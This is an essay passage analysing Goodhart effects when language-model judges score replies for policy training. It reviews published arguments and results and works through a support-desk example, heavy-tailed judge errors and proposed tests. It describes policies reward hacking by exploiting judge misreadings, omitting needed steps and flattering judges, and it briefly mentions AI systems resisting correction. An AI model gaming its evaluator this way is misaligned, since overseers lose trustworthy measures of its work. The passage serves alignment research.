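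If Yudkowsky is right, even a judge whose verdicts match the operator's on every reply seen in training can't ensure that the policy learns to help customers. The policy may have learned that, or only to write what the judge rates highly, and the two may lead to different replies only in situations that training didn't cover. No improvement in how the judge reads "concise" would determine which one the policy learned.

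Soares argued that knowing what to do when a woman in labour needs a lift and the car has a flat tyre is different from naming something that stays good when a powerful system pursues it, and predicted that finding GPT-4's concept of "moral" and optimising hard for it would cause trouble. Soares also recalled Yudkowsky's argument that an AI unsure whether its goal was what people value or what they approve of could construct an example that only looked good and see how people rated it. Training a policy does something similar by accident, since it samples many replies and reinforces those the judge rewards.

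Bensinger argued that goals which work well under weak optimisation tend to break down under strong optimisation. In Bensinger's view, this is obvious with smiley faces because the goal is so simple, but far more complex goals also break down in ways that are harder to see. Bensinger also asked what problem asking an AI about human values would solve, since developers could already ask a human.

A language-model judge can grade every reply in a long training run, which people can't do. But if optimising hard for a person's approval gives bad results, optimising equally hard for an accurate copy of that approval will give the same ones. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, rewarded models for evasive replies even though no language-model judge was involved.

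### The case for relocation

A policy rewarded by word count exploits whatever the formula leaves out. If a language-model judge replaces the formula, the policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes and any requirement that neither the criterion nor the judge supplies. These failures can be harder to notice, because a fluent reply with one step missing may pass a casual check, while an empty reply is obviously useless.

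Some gaps would remain even if a judge read the criterion perfectly. In another comment on Barnett's essay, Wentworth wrote that MIRI researchers seemed to mean that people's answers to moral questions differ from their values and are an unsafe target for strong optimisation. The same problem arises on a smaller scale at the support desk, where the operator wants customers to sign in and passes replies that look likely to achieve this. A judge that reproduced the operator's verdicts exactly would have no reading gap, but a policy could still learn to write replies that convince the operator and don't get customers signed in.

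Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that a trained model never exactly satisfies its objective, because data, model size and computing power are limited, and that no formal objective fully captures what a developer wants. For example, a vision model that learned to recognise insects in natural photographs may fail on unusual backgrounds because it associated insects with leaves. Similarly, a judge tested only on ordinary replies could rely on a feature that accompanies completeness only in those replies. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how far they optimise.

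Whether an unknown breaking point justifies a fixed limit depends on whether developers can recover after passing that point. The support-desk operator can grade replies regularly, notice the decline and return to a saved version. Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about systems that could do irreversible harm or might resist correction, and their argument is much stronger for those systems. Showing that some discrepancy is inevitable also doesn't show how much damage it will do.

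### Evidence for a middle view

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a flawed proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. For each world, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at varying distances from it. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose and then fell.

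They explain the fall geometrically. Each reward function points in a direction through the space of possible behaviours, and the best behaviour lies at a corner of that space. If the proxy points in nearly the same direction as the true reward, both lead to the same corner. If the angle between them exceeds a critical value, strong optimisation takes the policy to a different corner. A good enough proxy can therefore be safe even under full optimisation, as those who argue that natural-language criteria remove Goodhart effects would hope.

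The 19.3% figure depends on which worlds and proxies the researchers sampled, so it is not an estimate for language-model judges. Written replies can vary in far more ways than paths across a grid, so a policy has many more corners to end up in.

Better proxies also helped in work with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against reward models trained to imitate a "gold standard" scorer. The gold score typically rose and then fell. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the fall was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. Reward models don't read a written criterion, though, so this result supports the middle view only by analogy.

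On that view, a capable judge mostly avoids reading criteria too literally, and misreadings and random errors decrease as judges improve. The remaining failures come from things a judge can't learn by reading the criterion, such as a trade-off the author never stated, a case the author hasn't decided, or a fault in the app that neither the author nor the judge knows about. When a rule's text conflicts with its purpose, even an excellent judge has to choose between them.

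### Splitting the score into quality and error

Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise. In the terms used here:

score = intended quality + reading error + noise

Intended quality is the score the criterion's author would give a reply. Reading error here means any systematic difference between the judge's score and intended quality, including differences caused by biases unrelated to the criterion. Noise is the variation in scores when the same judge scores the same reply more than once. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true reward stays level or falls.

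Suppose the operator scores many replies and keeps the best. Quality and reading error are independent and both follow normal distributions (bell curves), with averages of 0. Quality has a variance of 1, and the operator averages enough runs to remove the noise. A reply's expected quality is then

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of reading error)

If the reading error has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Each point of score above the average corresponds to 0.8 points of quality on average, so a reply that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. With a better judge, whose error has a variance of 0.05, the fraction is 1 / 1.05 ≈ 0.95, and a reply with the same score has an expected quality of about 2.86.

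Noise would add to the denominator. If one run of the weaker judge had a noise variance of 0.25, the fraction would be 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. Averaging ten runs would raise it to 1 / 1.275 ≈ 0.78, but no number of runs could raise it above 0.8.

These figures support the view that natural-language criteria remove Goodhart effects, because the loss is modest and shrinks as the judge improves, and a higher score always means a higher expected quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same kind of model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed.

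### When large errors are more common than large merits

The reassurance depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A third judge could read 999 replies in 1,000 perfectly and overrate the other one by at least 3 points, with mistakes becoming eight times rarer each time their size doubles. The variance of its error would be only about 0.027, making it the best of the three judges by that measure.

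The next table shows what happens when the operator keeps the reply with the highest score.

| Replies to choose from | Best quality among them | Quality of the winner, normal error with variance 0.25 | Typical largest error of the third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | Usually none |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 34 |

Choosing from more replies keeps improving the winner when the judge's error is normally distributed, but the third judge has almost certainly misread the winner among 10,000 replies. Among a million, the winner's quality is about average, although the operator had a reply nearly 5 points better. The third judge's error has a heavier tail than quality, so extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, score and quality become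 negatively correlated among the top scores.

Developers often try to limit such damage by penalizing a model for moving too far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this may fail when the error has a heavy tail. A policy can stay close to the starting model on nearly every reply and get a huge reward from a few extreme ones, with no gain in quality. The paper notes that training may not end up at such a policy, since other policies also score highly.

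A bounded reward prevents this failure, and most judges return bounded scores, such as pass or fail. But a bound only limits how much an error can raise the reward, so the reply itself can still be very bad. If the third judge's scores were capped at 5, roughly 250 of the million replies would tie for the maximum, almost all because the judge had misread them.

An operator can't rule out a heavy tail by checking overall agreement, because the third judge is right 99.9% of the time. The check has to include the replies with the highest scores.

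### When training changes the replies

The calculation also assumes that the operator selects from the same kind of replies they tested, but training produces new kinds. Karwowski and colleagues point out that optimising against a learned reward in effect changes the distribution of outputs, so a reward that was accurate on the old outputs may be wrong on the new ones.

Suppose one ordinary reply in two hundred leaves out a needed step, and the judge scores every other reply correctly. Leaving out the step lowers a reply's quality by 2 points, but the judge overrates the reply by 3, so its score rises by 1. In a test on ordinary replies, a reply that scored one point higher would be about 0.99 points better on average, because so few replies leave out a step.

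If training teaches a policy to always leave out the step, its average score rises by almost 1 point and its average quality falls by almost 2. The judge hasn't changed, and the test result was correct for the replies tested. The error also isn't independent of quality here, since leaving out the step raises the error and lowers quality.

### Where each kind of Goodhart effect enters

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. The table shows where each occurs between the criterion author's intention and the judge's verdict.

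| Kind | What goes wrong | Where it mainly enters | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors in the author's favour | The judge's reading, and noise in the verdict | The winning reply is partly one the judge happened to overrate |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds | The judge's reading of unfamiliar replies | Training produces ten-word replies, which nobody had graded |
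| Causal | The author's own intervention breaks the relationship | The step from intention to wording | The operator rewards shortness because the best staff write short replies |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | The verdict | A supplier adds text to its replies that flatters the judge |

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. The paper describes this as the easiest kind to beat, because someone who knows how reliable the measure is can correct for it. The factor of 0.8 is such a correction. It gives the operator a more realistic estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change which reply wins.

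Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. A better judge helps only if it still reads the criterion accurately there, and tests on ordinary replies can't show whether it does.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the causal case, in which the proxy and the goal are related but neither causes the other, so changing one may not affect the other. The support desk's experienced staff may write short replies because they know the answer. Picking short replies from the archive would then find good ones, but training a policy to write short replies wouldn't give it the staff's knowledge. Gao and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length and training produces longer answers that are no better. A judge that interpreted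 "short" exactly as the author meant it would not help with this kind of mistake by the author, though one that took the operator's purpose into account might.

Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model. They warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Most of the hacking in the rubric-training experiments can be explained without adversarial effects, since a policy can find a shortcut by chance, without planning to deceive the judge. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the different kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together. A reply with a missing step might win at first through ordinary overrating, and later through an extremal effect once training has made such replies common.

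### Evidence that would tell the views apart

The three views differ on what to expect as judges improve and training continues. In each test below, the criterion's author grades the results without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| Test | If removal is right | If relocation is right | If the middle view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one criterion with several judges, each a better reader than the last | The gap between score and quality closes | The gap persists, perhaps in a new form | Failures from misreading fade, and failures from omissions stay |
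| Keep training against the best judge | Quality rises or levels off | Quality eventually falls | Quality falls if the criterion omits something that matters |
| Add a missing condition to the criterion and train again | Little changes, because the judge had already supplied it | The policy finds another gap | That failure stops, and others may remain |

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs come closest to the first test, and they fit the middle view best. With the stronger judge, the policy exploited misreadings less but still got worse in ways the rubric hardly penalised. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two judges, and no human author graded the results.

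If another model graded the results in the author's place and misread the criterion the same way the training judge did, the Goodhart effects would seem to have been removed. The support desk also needs to count successful sign-ins, in case the author is mistaking bad replies for good ones.

The first test also needs a sequence of steadily improving judges, which doesn't yet exist for some criteria, such as the quality of safety proposals in the TASTE benchmark.

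Barnett and Soares struggled to agree on a test of their own. Barnett asked for something that humans can do in specifying values but that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares expected that the model would not think of pointing such machines indirectly at what people would want on reflection, but called this only a tangential test of the relevant ability.

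The support desk can check for heavy tails without training anything. The operator has the judge score 5,000 ordinary replies, mixes the 50 highest-scoring ones with 50 random ones, and grades all 100 on the judge's scale. With normal error of variance 0.25, the top 50 should average about 3.0 in score and 2.4 in quality. If their quality averages closer to 1, they ranked highest mainly because of the judge's largest errors, and stronger selection will probably make the results worse.
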